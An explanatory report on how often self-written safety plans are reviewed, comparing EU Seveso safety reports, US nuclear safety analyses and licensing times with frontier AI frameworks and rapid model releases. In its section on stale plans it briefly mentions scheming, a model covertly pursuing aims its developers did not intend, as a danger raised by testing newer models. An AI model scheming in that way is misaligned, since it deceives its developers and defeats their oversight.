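# Rapid AI model releases and multi-year reviews of safety plans

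## What is a self-written safety plan, and when does it go out of date?

A self-written safety plan is a document in which a company running a dangerous operation explains what could go wrong, what it has done about it, and why it thinks that is enough. A public authority or other outsider then examines it. Chemical sites in the European Union, nuclear reactors in the United States and oil platforms in British waters operate under such plans, on multi-year cycles. Since 2023, developers of the most capable AI models, known as "frontier" models, have written similar documents about the severe harms their models might cause, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or attack computer networks. New frontier models arrive within months of one another, so a plan reviewed as infrequently as a chemical plant's could describe a product that its developer has already replaced several times.

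### Why the operator writes the plan

A state can write safety rules itself and send inspectors to enforce them, as Britain long did. *Safety and Health at Work* (1972), the report of a government committee led by Lord Robens, describes how this approach led to nearly 500 sets of detailed regulations, many of them out of date. Rules from 1921 covered a lead-making process that industry no longer used, and the rules for chemical works dated from 1922, long before modern petrochemical plants. The committee found that neither Parliament nor the civil service could keep so much detail current. It placed the primary responsibility for safety on the people who create the risks and the people who work with those risks.

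The tendency of law to lag behind technology is now called "the pacing problem", a term that appears in the subtitle of Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's 2011 book, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. In The Bridge (2018), Adam Thierer traced a similar idea to Larry Downes, who argued in 2009 that technology changes exponentially while legal systems change in small steps.

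The Robens principle took concrete form after major accidents. Barrell (1992), in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, names the two that mattered most for chemical plants: an explosion at Flixborough in England, which killed 28 workers in 1974, and a release of dioxin at Seveso in Italy in 1976. In *The Development of Safety Legislation*, Lord Cullen (1996), the judge who had led the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, explained why these accidents called for a new kind of law. He compared them with a colliery accident of 1862, in which a broken engine beam blocked the only shaft and 204 miners suffocated. Parliament responded to that accident by requiring every seam to have two ways out. No single rule would be enough for major chemical accidents, because they tend to come from several faults coinciding, and the next combination will probably differ from the last. British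 regulations of 1984 instead required each manufacturer to look for the hazards of its own plant and demonstrate that it had them under control.

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) supplies the general theory. A regulator can dictate equipment, set a result that firms must achieve, or require firms to plan. Requiring plans works comparatively well where firms differ a good deal and the regulator has trouble measuring the outcome. The risk of a rare catastrophe is extremely hard to measure, since a plant that has never exploded may be safe or may only have been lucky. Planning duties also leave decisions to the people who know most about the risks. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) makes much the same argument for AI, where the expertise is mostly inside a few companies and nobody can yet say with confidence which precise precautions are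 adequate.

Whoever writes a safety plan has the best information about it but also the most to gain from a favourable answer, so somebody else examines the plan. People have disagreed about how much power the examiner should have. In 1979 Britain's Advisory Committee on Major Hazards argued that heavy-handed licensing shifts responsibility away from the operator and discourages innovation. It preferred "supervised self-regulation". So under the 1984 regulations the inspectorate never formally approved a plan, though it could keep demanding improvements until the information satisfied it. Cullen wanted stricter control of oil platforms, whose crews cannot easily escape. There the regulator had to accept the plan before the operator could lawfully proceed. Some in the industry objected. Barrell, who headed the offshore safety regulator, replied that it made no sense to demand a demonstration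 of safety and then neither accept nor reject it. The rules for American meat processors are more lenient. Their hazard plans need no advance approval, although inspectors can later find a plan inadequate.

These choices determine whether a slow examination delays the operation. Under a rule of *prior approval*, the operator must wait for acceptance before going ahead. Without that rule, the operation continues during the examination, and the examiner may be studying something that has since changed.

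The approach is widely used, but Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence that it prevents accidents as a whole, partly because such evidence is hard to gather when disasters are rare. Practitioners mostly think the approach works, while critics say it can produce a false sense of assurance.

### The documents

In the European chemical industry, the self-written safety plan is called a **safety report**. *Directive 2012/18/EU* (European Parliament and Council, 2012), usually known as Seveso III, requires one from the operator of any "upper-tier" site, meaning a site with large enough quantities of dangerous substances. In the report, the operator must show that it has identified its major-accident hazards and taken the necessary measures against them. It must also show that it has designed, built and maintained the installation with adequate safety, and that it has an internal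 emergency plan. The operator sends the report to the *competent authority*, the public body that examines it and inspects the site. The authority must give its conclusions "within a reasonable period" and can forbid the site to operate. The operator must review the report at least every five years.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US reactors, requires every applicant for an operating licence to submit a **final safety analysis report** (FSAR). The report describes the facility, states its design bases and operating limits, and analyses the safety of the components and of the plant as a whole. Once the reactor is running, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Maintenance of records, making of reports* requires the licensee to update the FSAR at least once every 24 months. Updating does not reopen the licence. The commission's *Periodic Updating of Final Safety Analysis Reports*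 (1980), which introduced the duty, explained that staff might review the new pages but would not formally approve them.

**Safety case** is a broader term for a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. A safety case starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. Its scope is the set of conditions under which the argument holds, and it supports no conclusion outside them.

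AI developers write two main kinds of document. One is the **frontier framework**, a developer's own statement of how it will assess and manage severe risks across all its most capable models. At its core, as *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) describes it, the developer names *capability thresholds* in advance. These are levels of ability that it presumes too dangerous without further protection. One might be the ability to give meaningful help to someone building a chemical or biological weapon. The developer commits to adding safeguards if a model reaches a threshold, or to halting if the safeguards fall short. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote the earliest frameworks voluntarily, but California's Senate Bill 53 requires the largest developers to publish one (California State Assembly committee analysis, 2025).

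A **model report** covers the risks and safeguards of a single model, and developers often publish it as a "system card". Signatories of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI must send such a report to the EU's AI Office before putting a model on the market, as the law firm BCLP explains in *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

A model report can stay accurate after a new model comes out, because the new model gets its own report. The framework has to cover both models, so its thresholds and list of dangers apply to models that did not exist when the developer wrote it. It can therefore go out of date more easily than a model report, as a chemical site's safety report can between reviews.

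### Three time spans and some arithmetic

People arguing about whether review can keep up with AI often confuse three lengths of time. The first is the time between changes in the hazard, which depends on the technology and on the company's decisions. The second is the *review interval*, the longest time that a rule allows between two reviews of the plan. The third is the time an examination takes, from the day the document arrives to the day the examiner reaches a conclusion. A plan with a five-year review interval may still be examined quickly, and a long examination does not mean that the next one is far off.

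Legislators can change the review interval by amending a number, but examination time is harder to change because it depends on how difficult the subject is and how many qualified people the authority employs. When Britain moved offshore safety to a new division in 1991, Barrell's organisation began with about 100 staff and aimed for about 400 within three years. The regulations set submission dates early enough to leave time for assessment before the operator made decisions it could not reverse.

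Let *T* be the review interval in months, *g* the months between one generation of a product and the next, and *e* the months an examination takes. Then:

- *T*/*g* generations pass between one review and the next.
- The plan is on average *T*/2 months old, provided that each review brings it fully up to date.
- If *e* is greater than *g*, an examination that starts when a generation appears will end after the next generation has replaced it.

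As an illustration, suppose reviews are 60 months apart (*T* = 60) and a new generation appears every four months (*g* = 4). If a generation appears on the day of one review, its fifteenth successor appears on the day of the next. The plan's average age is 30 months, and it describes the newest generation for only the first four months, about 7 per cent of the time. A six-month examination that began when a generation was released would end two months after the next one appeared. Reviewing the plan every year would reduce the number of new generations per review interval from 15 to three, but the six-month examination would still end too late.

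The information in real documents can be somewhat older than *T*/2 suggests, because an American FSAR update may leave out anything that happened in the six months before filing. If updates are 24 months apart, the longest gap permitted, the information could be six months old on the day of filing and 30 months old just before the next update, or 18 months old on average.

All this rests on the strong assumption that every generation changes the hazard. A new model may be cheaper or faster without being more dangerous. If only every fifth generation mattered, the hazard in the example would change every 20 months, and three relevant changes would fall between reviews instead of 15. If a chemical plant ran unaltered for five years, its safety report from the start of that period might still be accurate. Whether a plan is out of date depends on how many relevant changes have happened since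 somebody last checked it, not on its age alone.

The sum also holds only if nobody updates the plan between reviews. Most industrial regimes guard against that with *update triggers*, events that require a review before the interval ends. According to the Oil & Gas Journal (1990), Cullen called for oil platform plans to be updated both at regular intervals and after any significant change in circumstances. A trigger that caught every relevant change would make *T* almost irrelevant, because the operator would rewrite the plan each time. The binding limit would then be *e*, the time the examiner needs. For a product that changes every few months, a shorter review interval therefore shifts the difficulty from writing the plan to examining it.

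### Three ways a plan goes stale

A *stale plan* is one whose description or risk analysis no longer matches what the company is operating. Most obviously, a plan goes stale when the plant or model it covers changes. The Flixborough explosion began with a badly designed modification, and an analysis of the plant before the modification would have missed the part that failed. Pistillo gives the example of OpenAI's framework, published in December 2023, when the latest publicly available model was GPT-4. By January 2025 the company's newer models were much more capable than GPT-4, and testing them had raised a danger that the framework did not cover, called scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend.

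Sometimes **knowledge of the installation changes** while the installation stays the same. Under Seveso III, an operator must review its safety report when new facts or new technical knowledge justify it, including lessons from accidents and, as far as possible, from near misses. An accident at one company can therefore suddenly make another company's report out of date. With AI, users may find a better way to prompt a model and draw out an ability that the developer's tests missed, even though the model has not changed.

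**The surroundings can change** too. A reactor's safety analysis depends partly on how many people live nearby, which can change as towns grow. In its 1980 rule, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told licensees to report small departures from the projected population only if these affected the conclusions about public safety and the licensee had prepared new analyses that the commission required. For an AI model, the surroundings include who can use it and what other resources those people have. A safety case written for a few hundred vetted testers would not hold for a service open to anyone with a free account.

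In AI, the reasons a safety plan goes out of date are hard to separate. Better "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, might count as a change to the system or to its surroundings, and better prompting might count as new knowledge. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case with a single margin for both, and for a limited amount of further training, because each can make the model more capable. The margin allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and scaffolding. Once the model's progress has used up the margin, the developer must prepare a new case.

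The distinction still matters when designing an update trigger. In principle, an operator always knows about its own modifications because it makes them. But new knowledge may first appear in another organization's laboratory or accident report, and the surroundings can change without any decision by the company. A trigger tied only to modifications, or only to the release of a new model, will miss both new knowledge and changed surroundings.

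## When must a Seveso safety report be reviewed?

The Seveso III directive requires operators to review their safety reports at least every five years, and sooner in some cases. Article 10 covers reviews prompted by accidents or new knowledge, and Article 11 covers those prompted by changes that operators make to their own sites. Both articles leave much to the operator's judgement, and Britain and France have each specified in more detail what a review involves.

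### Article 10: the report and its review

The European Parliament and Council require upper-tier operators to show that they have identified hazards and taken measures against them. Operators must also show that they have put into effect a major-accident prevention policy, which sets out their overall aims, and a safety management system, which is the organisation and procedures that carry out the policy. The report must contain the information that public authorities need to prepare an emergency plan for the area outside the site. Authorities also use this information to decide whether to allow new housing or businesses nearby. If an outdated report understates how far a toxic cloud would travel, planners could approve houses in a dangerous place.

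The operator must review the safety report every five years and after any major accident at its own site. New knowledge also requires a review if the operator judges it important enough to justify one, or if the authority does and requests it. Article 10 does not list changed surroundings separately, though a new housing estate next to the site could presumably count as a new fact that justifies a review.

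The operator must send updated parts of the report to the authority "without delay", but the authority has a "reasonable period" to give its conclusions. At a new site, the authority must give them before construction or operation begins. An existing site can keep operating while officials examine an updated report, unless they prohibit operation. Britain kept the open-ended "reasonable period" for its own authority in *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (2015), known as COMAH.

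### Article 11: changes to the site

Article 11 covers changes to an installation, a storage facility, a process or the whole establishment. It also covers changes to the nature, physical form or quantity of the dangerous substances, so a company could come under the article without building anything.

The operator then has to decide whether the modification "could have significant consequences for major-accident hazards" or could move the site between the lower and upper tiers. The word "could" means that the operator has to consider what might go wrong before making the change. The article gives no figure for "significant", but SLR Consulting's *COMAH safety reports* (2024) lists examples from British guidance, such as switching from liquid to gaseous chlorine, replacing daily road tankers with weekly ship deliveries, moving a control room, and running equipment beyond its original design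 life. Putting more people in an occupied building can also count, because an explosion would endanger more people.

If the change is significant, the operator reviews and, where necessary, updates the safety report, the prevention policy, the safety management system and the notification, in which the operator gives the authority basic details of what the site does and which substances it holds.

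Finally, the operator must give the authority the details of those updates before making the modification. This *change notification* does not require the authority's approval. Article 11 sets no minimum notice and does not oblige the operator to wait for a reply, although the authority can still prohibit a seriously deficient site from operating. Some other industries must wait for consent to certain changes, and national law may be stricter than Article 11. In France, a modification that the law classes as "substantial" needs a new environmental authorisation, supported by a full safety report, according to *Evolution des pratiques de contrôle des études de dangers et documents apparentés* (2019), the Ministère de la Transition écologique et solidaire's slides on how inspectors should treat these documents.

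### Reviewing without rewriting

The five-year limit is long compared with the yearly reviews in some AI laws, but an operator may review its report sooner, and a review need not produce a new report. Regulation 10 of COMAH, *Review of safety reports*, is clearer on both points than the directive. The operator must review the report and revise it "where it is necessary", no later than five years after last sending it to the authority or, if the operator did not have to send it, after the last review.

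The British triggers follow the directive, with one addition. An operator must also review the report after changing its safety management system in a way that could significantly affect how it prevents major accidents or limits their consequences. Replacing the maintenance department with a contractor might qualify, even if the equipment stayed the same. When a planned modification prompts the review, the operator must send the authority the revised parts before making the change. If the review leads to no revisions, the operator must tell the authority so in writing, which creates a record of the review.

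Under the previous version of the regulations, few British operators sent in revisions to their safety reports between the five-year deadlines, according to *COMAH Competent Authority Strategy for COMAH Regulation 8* (Beals, 2004). Beals was a principal inspector at the Health and Safety Executive, which shares the job of competent authority with the environment agencies. The inspectors regarded the five-year review as a "back-stop". If operators reviewed their reports whenever something important changed, the five-year review would be a light exercise that revealed little new information. But the authority received far fewer revisions than it expected, and many operators thought they had to resubmit the entire report every five years.

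Beals thought companies had probably assessed the risks of their changes but not added the results to their safety reports, perhaps because the first round of submissions had kept them busy. That would be less alarming than unassessed changes, but the authority would still have been working from old descriptions of the sites. It also faced a rush of reviews in February 2005, five years after the first large batch of reports.

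Twenty years later, SLR Consulting wrote that most companies still wait until the deadline approaches before "dusting off" their reports. This is weak evidence, because the firm sells help with such reviews and cites no survey, but it fits what Beals saw. The firm recommends a review every year or so, because the work can take many weeks and the authority's assessment adds more time.

### The French review notice

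Until 2017, French operators revised the whole safety report (*étude de dangers*) at every periodic review. The Ministère de l'Environnement's *Avis du 8 février 2017 relatif au réexamen quinquennal* (2017) replaced the full revision with a shorter "review notice". The operator uses it to work out whether the existing report still holds, then sends the notice to the prefect, the central government's local representative. Inspectors then analyse it.

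Tillier, Bolvin and Vallée (2022), in *The Periodical Review of Safety Report in France for Upper-tier Seveso Establishments*, explain the procedure and criticise parts of it. All three work at Ineris, the national institute for industrial environment and risks. France had 725 upper-tier sites in 2020, and each must cover these eleven points:

1. **Good practice.** Have professional bodies published better standards, for example on protecting equipment from floods?
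2. **Safety technology.** Are there now more reliable sensors, or automatic shut-off systems that respond faster?
3. **Science.** Have researchers learned anything new about the substances or the ways in which they burn, explode or spread? The ministry's slides give the reclassification of nitric acid as toxic as an example.
4. **Rules.** Are there new national regulations, or new orders from the prefect for this site?
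5. **Shortcomings.** What did inspectors and the company's own checks find, and did the company's response work?
6. **Ageing.** What have the compulsory checks on older equipment revealed?
7. **Modifications.** What has the company changed that affects the accident scenarios in the report?
8. **Failures and accidents.** Which safety measures have failed, and what can the company learn from accidents and near misses at the site, elsewhere in the group and across the industry?
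9. **Emergency exercises.** What went wrong when people practised the emergency plans or used them?
10. **Surroundings.** Are there more people nearby, or a new neighbouring plant where an accident could set off another one here?
11. **Risk analysis.** In light of everything above, does the analysis of what could go wrong need to change?

The list covers modifications, new knowledge and changed surroundings, so checking each point should show whether any of these has made the report out of date. Some points, such as the inspection history, do not normally appear in a French safety report. Tillier and colleagues see their inclusion as an advantage over the old routine, under which an operator could rewrite hundreds of pages without having to consider these points.

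The operator then answers three questions. Are the safety measures still suitable, or would new ones be worthwhile at a proportionate cost? Do the report's conclusions still hold? Is the site still compatible with its surroundings? The answers determine what happens to the report:

| Answers | What happens to the report | What the operator sends |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to all three, and nothing needs correcting | It stays as it is | The notice alone |
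| Yes to all three, with minor corrections | The operator updates it | The notice and the updated report |
| No to at least one | The operator revises it, wholly or in part | The notice and the revised report |

An update might correct the diagrams and descriptions of equipment. A revision reopens the analysis. Inspectors examine the revised version and may propose new conditions for the site. They do not need to study an updated report if they accept the operator's conclusion that no revision is needed, according to *Le réexamen quinquennal des études de dangers des établissements Seveso seuil haut*, an undated information sheet from the authority for the Centre-Val de Loire region.

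This arrangement saves a lot of work, since a notice runs to a few dozen pages and a full report to a few hundred. It also gives the operator a reason to answer yes three times, because a single no means more writing, closer examination and possibly new obligations. The main safeguard is that inspectors who disagree with the answers can demand a revision at any time. The 2019 slides told inspectors to spend more of their time checking on site whether the company does what it has promised. The ministry also insisted that examining a report or a notice does not validate it, so the company remains responsible for the contents.

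The ministry's 2017 text is meant to prevent revisions that would achieve little, so the need for a new report depends on the effect on the risk, however new the method is. A more refined version of the software that models fires or gas clouds does not by itself justify a new report. The discovery that existing models had seriously underestimated a danger could justify one, if it significantly changed the distances at which people might be hurt.

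A company with a large site may divide its report into parts, each with its own five-year review deadline. It might then review one part or another almost every year, while any given part could still be nearly five years old.

### Small changes that add up

Point 7, on modifications, matters most for changes that were each too small to require a review when the operator made them. In France, a major modification leads to a new safety report, but the operator only has to inform the authority of a minor one. A busy plant can undergo many minor modifications in five years. The 2017 text tells the operator to consider whether, together, they undermine the risk analysis.

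If a hypothetical company makes five changes to a unit, and each raises the yearly probability of a certain gas release by 20 per cent, each change might seem insignificant. But if their effects multiply, the release becomes about two and a half times as likely (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5). If the number of people living within reach of the gas has also doubled, the expected number of people exposed each year is about five times as high. French safety reports place each possible accident in a grid of probability against the number of people exposed, with zones for acceptable risk, unacceptable risk, and risk that the company must reduce as far as is reasonably practicable. Several small changes could move an accident from one zone to another.

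Changes can also interact. A new tank and a rerouted pipe might each be harmless alone, but a fire at the tank could now reach the pipe. According to the ministry's slides, point 7 tests the assumption that modifications judged minor individually do not together weaken control of the risk. The slides specifically mention such domino effects. Beals made the same argument for the British five-year review. A periodic review is therefore useful even where operators follow the triggers faithfully, because applying a trigger to one change at a time can miss the combined effect of several.

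### What the Lubrizol fire added

At about 2.40 a.m. on 26 September 2019, a large fire broke out at Lubrizol's upper-tier chemical site in Rouen and at a neighbouring warehouse, as the environmental inspector Lavérie recounts in *Lubrizol*. The French government published stricter rules a year later and summarised them in *Les évolutions réglementaires post-Lubrizol* (2020).

Two of the changes concern the safety report. Operators must now state the main types of decomposition product that a fire could release. These form when stored chemicals break down in the heat, and they may not be on the site's inventory. Emergency services need this information to judge how toxic the smoke is for their crews and for the people living under it.

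The government also strengthened the search for better technology by requiring each five-year review to include a survey of proven, suitable and affordable technologies that would significantly improve control of the risks. The operator must do this wherever its accident scenarios fall on the risk grid, even if the current risk looks acceptable. It must rank the options by how much they would reduce the risk and by cost, then explain which it will install and when. Tillier and colleagues report that the authority decided against publishing guidance on what to include, because it wanted each operator to think about its own site.

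Other new rules cover information that would be useless if it were five years old. Since January 2022, French Seveso sites have had to keep a list of the hazardous materials in each storage zone and update it every day, with a physical count at least once a year. For other products, a weekly update may be enough. Firefighters and health authorities must be able to access the list even during an accident. Operators still use a five-year cycle to review their analysis of the accidents these materials could cause.

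### Two reviews in practice

*Rapport de l'Inspection des installations classées* (2024), by DREAL Normandie, the regional environment directorate, illustrates how the notice works at another Lubrizol site, at Oudalle near Le Havre. In November 2022 the company filed a notice for a production unit and the linked acid-recovery plant and incinerator. It wanted to downgrade some of the official risk-control measures but did not list them or analyse the effect. The inspectors said it could either supply a proper analysis or keep the 2014 safety reports in force. In April 2024 Lubrizol chose to keep the old reports.

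The notice mentioned that since 2014 the site had added two reactors, changed the products in the old ones, and switched its incinerator from fuel oil to natural gas. The inspectors pointed out that a different fuel necessarily meant different dangers and safety measures, but the notice did not describe them. During the visit the company said that an accident at the incinerator would have no effects beyond the site boundary. The inspectors told it to explain such changes properly in its next notice and took no further action on this point. That notice is due by 30 November 2027, when the analysis will be about 13 years old.

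Lubrizol had told the authority about the new reactors separately in 2018, and the inspectors judged the overall situation acceptable. But the plan was still partly out of date after the five-year review, and anyone relying on the 2014 reports alone would have been wrong about which fuel the incinerator used.

The DREAL Normandie's *Rapport de l'Inspection des installations classées* (2026) covers a unit at Chevron Oronite's additives plant in Gonfreville-l'Orcher. In June 2025, the company sent an updated report and a notice that it had changed a tank's use. Inspectors visited in July 2026. Staff told the inspectors that the change had been temporary and had since been reversed, but the inspectors found that the tank's label did not match this account. The company later explained that it had reassigned the tank again.

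Chevron Oronite had a form and an internal committee for approving such changes. On the form for this tank, somebody had entered a question mark for whether the liquid's viscosity was suitable. The inspectors asked for proof that the company had checked this, and that the committee had considered the risks of an earlier change of contents in August 2024. They also found that the company had fitted an isolation valve after a tank overflowed in 2021, but this was missing from the notice. Without that information, they could not tell whether other tanks needed the same valve. They accepted the review as a whole, but noted that they had checked only selected items.

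At Oudalle, the inspectors reported about 17 months after the company filed its notice, and at Gonfreville, about 13 months after. The five-year period ran from the filing, so less than four years remained when the inspectors finished. Two cases from one region cannot show what is typical in France or the EU.

### The limits that Ineris found

Tillier and colleagues support the review notice but see two weaknesses that it shares with the old system of automatic revisions. The law does not explicitly require operators to redo the risk analysis. An operator must consider, at point 11, whether the analysis needs to change, and may decide that it does not.

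Redoing the analysis is a much larger job and can take a long time for a whole site. A working group goes back to the tables or "bow ties", diagrams that show the causes of an accident on one side and its consequences on the other. For each event, the group checks whether the causes are still possible, whether there are new ones, and whether the safety measures still work. Ineris considers the time well spent, partly because participants learn what could happen and what each safety device is for. It recommends redoing the analysis at least every five years, and preferably updating it with every change.

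The Chevron Oronite inspection supports that advice. The company had carried out a HAZOP, a systematic study in which a team looks for deviations in a process and their causes. The team found a new cause for an accident scenario already in the safety report, and the company added automatic valve closures in response. A review that only checked whether known facts had changed might have missed this cause, because it could have been there all along.

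The duty arguably exists already in substance, because Article 10 requires the operator to demonstrate that it has identified its possible accident scenarios, which seems hard to do with an obsolete analysis. But an inspector who wants a company to repeat the analysis would have a stronger case with an explicit rule.

Ineris is also concerned that the safety report can become a purely administrative document. It wants people to use the report for inspections, emergency planning and checks of safety equipment, which they can do only if it is up to date. Ineris thinks a five-year review is a good occasion to take stock, but that constant upkeep would be better.

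### How well the directive works across the EU

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) summarises what the 27 member states reported for 2019 to 2022. In 2022 the directive covered 11,059 sites, of which about 43 per cent, or roughly 4,750, were upper-tier and had to maintain safety reports. Authorities inspected 65 per cent of upper-tier sites at least once a year, down from 69 per cent in the previous period. The directive allows a different frequency if the authority has systematically appraised the hazards, so the remaining sites were not necessarily in breach. Nine countries prohibited a total of 67 sites from operating because of serious deficiencies.

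When the European Commission announced its *Seveso III Implementation Report* (2025), it gave an average of just under 22 major accidents a year. That average matches the 87 events the full report lists over four years, but only 62 of them were major accidents. Another 24 were near misses and one was an "other" event. The average for major accidents in the database was therefore between 15 and 16 a year, although it may rise as countries finish their investigations. The Commission regards the figures as evidence that the directive helps to keep major accidents rare. The figures are consistent with that, but they cannot separate the effect of safety reports from the effects of inspections, better technology or changes in industry.

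The Commission does not report how many operators reviewed their safety reports on time. Its closest figure is for *external emergency plans*, which public authorities prepare for the area around a site using information from the operator. Authorities must review and test these plans at least every three years, but in 2022, 21 per cent of existing plans had gone untested for longer than that. Countries mostly blamed the COVID-19 pandemic, though some also cited a lack of staff, money or information. This figure does not measure safety report reviews, which are the operator's responsibility, so a site can have an up-to-date safety report and an external plan that is overdue for testing.

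## How long does it take to license a nuclear reactor?

A company needs approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before it can build or run a commercial reactor in the United States, so a slow review delays the reactor. One developer waited six years for approval of a design and applied for approval of a larger version in the meantime. Another got permission to build after two years. Since May 2025, a presidential order has required the NRC to decide within 18 months.

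### The steps

Part 50 of the NRC's regulations dates from 1956 and requires two approvals. A company first submits a preliminary safety analysis report to get a construction permit. This report is preliminary because much of the detailed design may be unfinished. The company then submits the final safety analysis report to get an operating licence.

Part 52, added in 1989, allows a company to settle many questions before anyone has chosen a site. In a **design certification**, the NRC approves a standard design by writing it into its regulations. A power company can then cite that design in its application, and the NRC does not normally reopen the questions it has resolved. The power company still needs a licence for its site, usually a combined licence to build the plant and, under certain conditions, to run it. A **standard design approval** is a simpler alternative that NRC staff issue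 without making a new regulation, but it does not bind the commissioners.

Staff first check that the application is complete enough to examine, which is called the acceptance review. They then write a safety evaluation, and there is a separate environmental review. For a construction permit, the commissioners decide whether the staff's work supports issuing it. Published review times can differ by months because some people count from the filing and others from the acceptance, and some stop at the safety evaluation and others at the permit.

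### NuScale: a design replaced during its review

According to the NRC (2023), NuScale Power applied on 31 December 2016 for certification of its small 50-megawatt reactor. The NRC announced on 30 March 2017 that it had accepted the application for review, published a proposed rule certifying the design on 1 July 2021, and published the final rule on 19 January 2023.

By then NuScale was seeking approval for a 77-megawatt module. According to the NRC's *NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval Application Review*, the company completed that application in a letter dated 31 December 2022, exactly six years after the first one. The examination of the first design took 19 days longer than the gap between the two applications. NRC staff approved the larger module in May 2025, two months ahead of schedule.

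The second review took about 29 months. It was shorter partly because a standard design approval does not need a new regulation, and making the regulation took up the last year and a half of the first review. But even the 54 months from the first application to the proposed rule were nearly twice as long as the second review. The staff presumably worked faster the second time partly because they already knew the technology, so the first review probably helped with the second design too.

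Much of the first review dealt with features that the existing rules did not cover. The NRC's staffing table covered at most two reactors per control room, and NuScale wanted to run up to 12 from one control room with six operators. The company had raised this in September 2015, more than a year before it applied. The NRC accepted the proposal and wrote a separate staffing requirement into the certification so future owners would not each have to request an exemption.

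The application also changed while staff were examining it. Water and steam can surge back and forth in the tubes of NuScale's steam generators. NuScale wrote in the second revision of its application that a device at the entrance to each tube "precludes" these surges, in the third that the device reduces them to acceptable limits, and in a later version that it reduces the potential for them. Staff based their evaluation on the second and third revisions. After issuing an advanced version of that evaluation, the NRC noticed gaps and inconsistencies in the newer text. NuScale had tested the devices only with water flowing forwards. A broken device could damage several tubes and interfere with emergency cooling.

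After six years, the NRC certified most of the design. It left this question unresolved, along with two narrower ones about radiation shielding and possible leaks from a gas-monitoring system. By then, the designer had already enlarged the reactor.

### Kemmerer: two years to a construction permit

TerraPower is building a 345-megawatt reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, that uses liquid sodium instead of water as its coolant. The NRC (2026) said the reactor's permit was the first it had authorised for a commercial reactor in nearly a decade.

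| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | TerraPower applies for a construction permit |
| May 2024 | The NRC accepts the application and sets a 27-month schedule, ending in August 2026 |
| February 2025 | The NRC brings the target forward to June 2026 |
| July 2025 | The NRC brings the target forward again, to the end of 2025 |
| October 2025 | The NRC issues the final environmental impact statement |
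| December 2025 | Staff issue the final safety evaluation |
| 4 March 2026 | The commissioners authorise the permit, which staff issue on 9 March |
| December 2026 | TerraPower is still preparing its application for an operating licence |

The NRC finished its safety evaluation about 18 months after accepting TerraPower's application, but issued the construction permit two years after the company applied. Nuclear News' *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit* (2026) uses the permit date to conclude that the NRC missed its end-of-2025 goal by three months. However, the July 2025 letter that set the goal gave 31 December as the deadline only for the safety evaluation and the environmental statement, according to Nuclear News' *More good news for TerraPower on Kemmerer construction permit*. The staff finished those two documents a month early.

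Neither figure includes the years of discussion between TerraPower and the NRC before March 2024. Such talks can settle difficult questions early, which shortens the formal review but does not necessarily reduce the total work.

The NRC finished its permit review five months ahead of its original schedule, but TerraPower now expects to complete the plant in 2030, three years after the Department of Energy's original target.

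The NRC must also review the operating licence application before the plant can run. In its *Response to TerraPower for Fee Exemption Request* (2026), dated 2 December, the NRC agreed to waive its fees for that review. TerraPower expects to be the first company to apply under a new set of licensing rules, Part 53, and the NRC wants to learn from the case. The NRC is still writing key guidance for applicants and its own staff, so staff will be working out how to apply the rules during their first review.

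### The 18-month clock

A 2019 law, the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, requires the NRC to set milestone schedules for its reviews and to report when it misses them. The NRC shortened many of these schedules, effective 23 May 2025. Staff now have 18 months to review an application for a new reactor's construction permit, licence or design certification, 12 months for licence renewals and most changes to existing licences, and one month for emergency amendments.

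On the same date, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which set stricter limits: 18 months from "the first required step in the regulatory process" to the final decision on building and operating a new reactor, and one year for a decision on continuing to run an existing one. The milestones cover only the period from the end of the acceptance review to the final safety evaluation. The order also called for fixed deadlines to replace nonbinding milestones. The NRC has left the fixed deadlines to a future rule.

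The difference would have mattered at Kemmerer, where the safety evaluation took about 18 months but the whole process took 24. It also matters at Long Mott in Texas, where the developer X-energy plans four gas-cooled reactors beside a Dow chemical plant. The NRC's *Long Mott Generating Station Xe-100 Power Reactor Application Documents* gives 31 March 2025 as the application date and 12 May as the acceptance date. The NRC issued the permit in November 2026, just under 18 months after acceptance but more than 19 months after filing.

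The order also used fees to enforce the timetable. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, so a longer review brings in more money. Under a rule that took effect in August 2026, the NRC must cap its fees for each review that involves a final safety evaluation.

Even an 18-month review would be slow for a product that changed every four months, as in the earlier example, because four new generations would appear before the review ended. The NRC is trying to shorten its reviews, while some proposals for AI would leave more time between releases.

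### Where the time comes from

Some of the changes save time by letting steps run in parallel. Members of the public or other parties can challenge an application in a contested hearing. These hearings used to wait until the staff had finished their technical review, and often took years. They will now start soon after the NRC admits a challenge. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) gives a target of about a year for most cases. The standards a reactor must meet stay the same.

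Other changes let applicants reuse earlier work. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a rule under which applicants can support a commercial licence application with tests from reactors that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has already demonstrated. They must identify differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. As with NuScale's larger module, the time saved depends on how closely the new reactor resembles the old one.

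The NRC is also reducing independent examination. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts established by law, advises the commissioners on reactor hazards. Executive Order 14300 restricted its work on permits and licences to issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy", and the NRC announced a rule to that effect in November 2026. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman in support of the change. The change may give the experts more time for unfamiliar designs, but somebody has to decide in advance what counts as novel, and NuScale's steam generator problem emerged only after staff had relied on the company's earlier descriptions.

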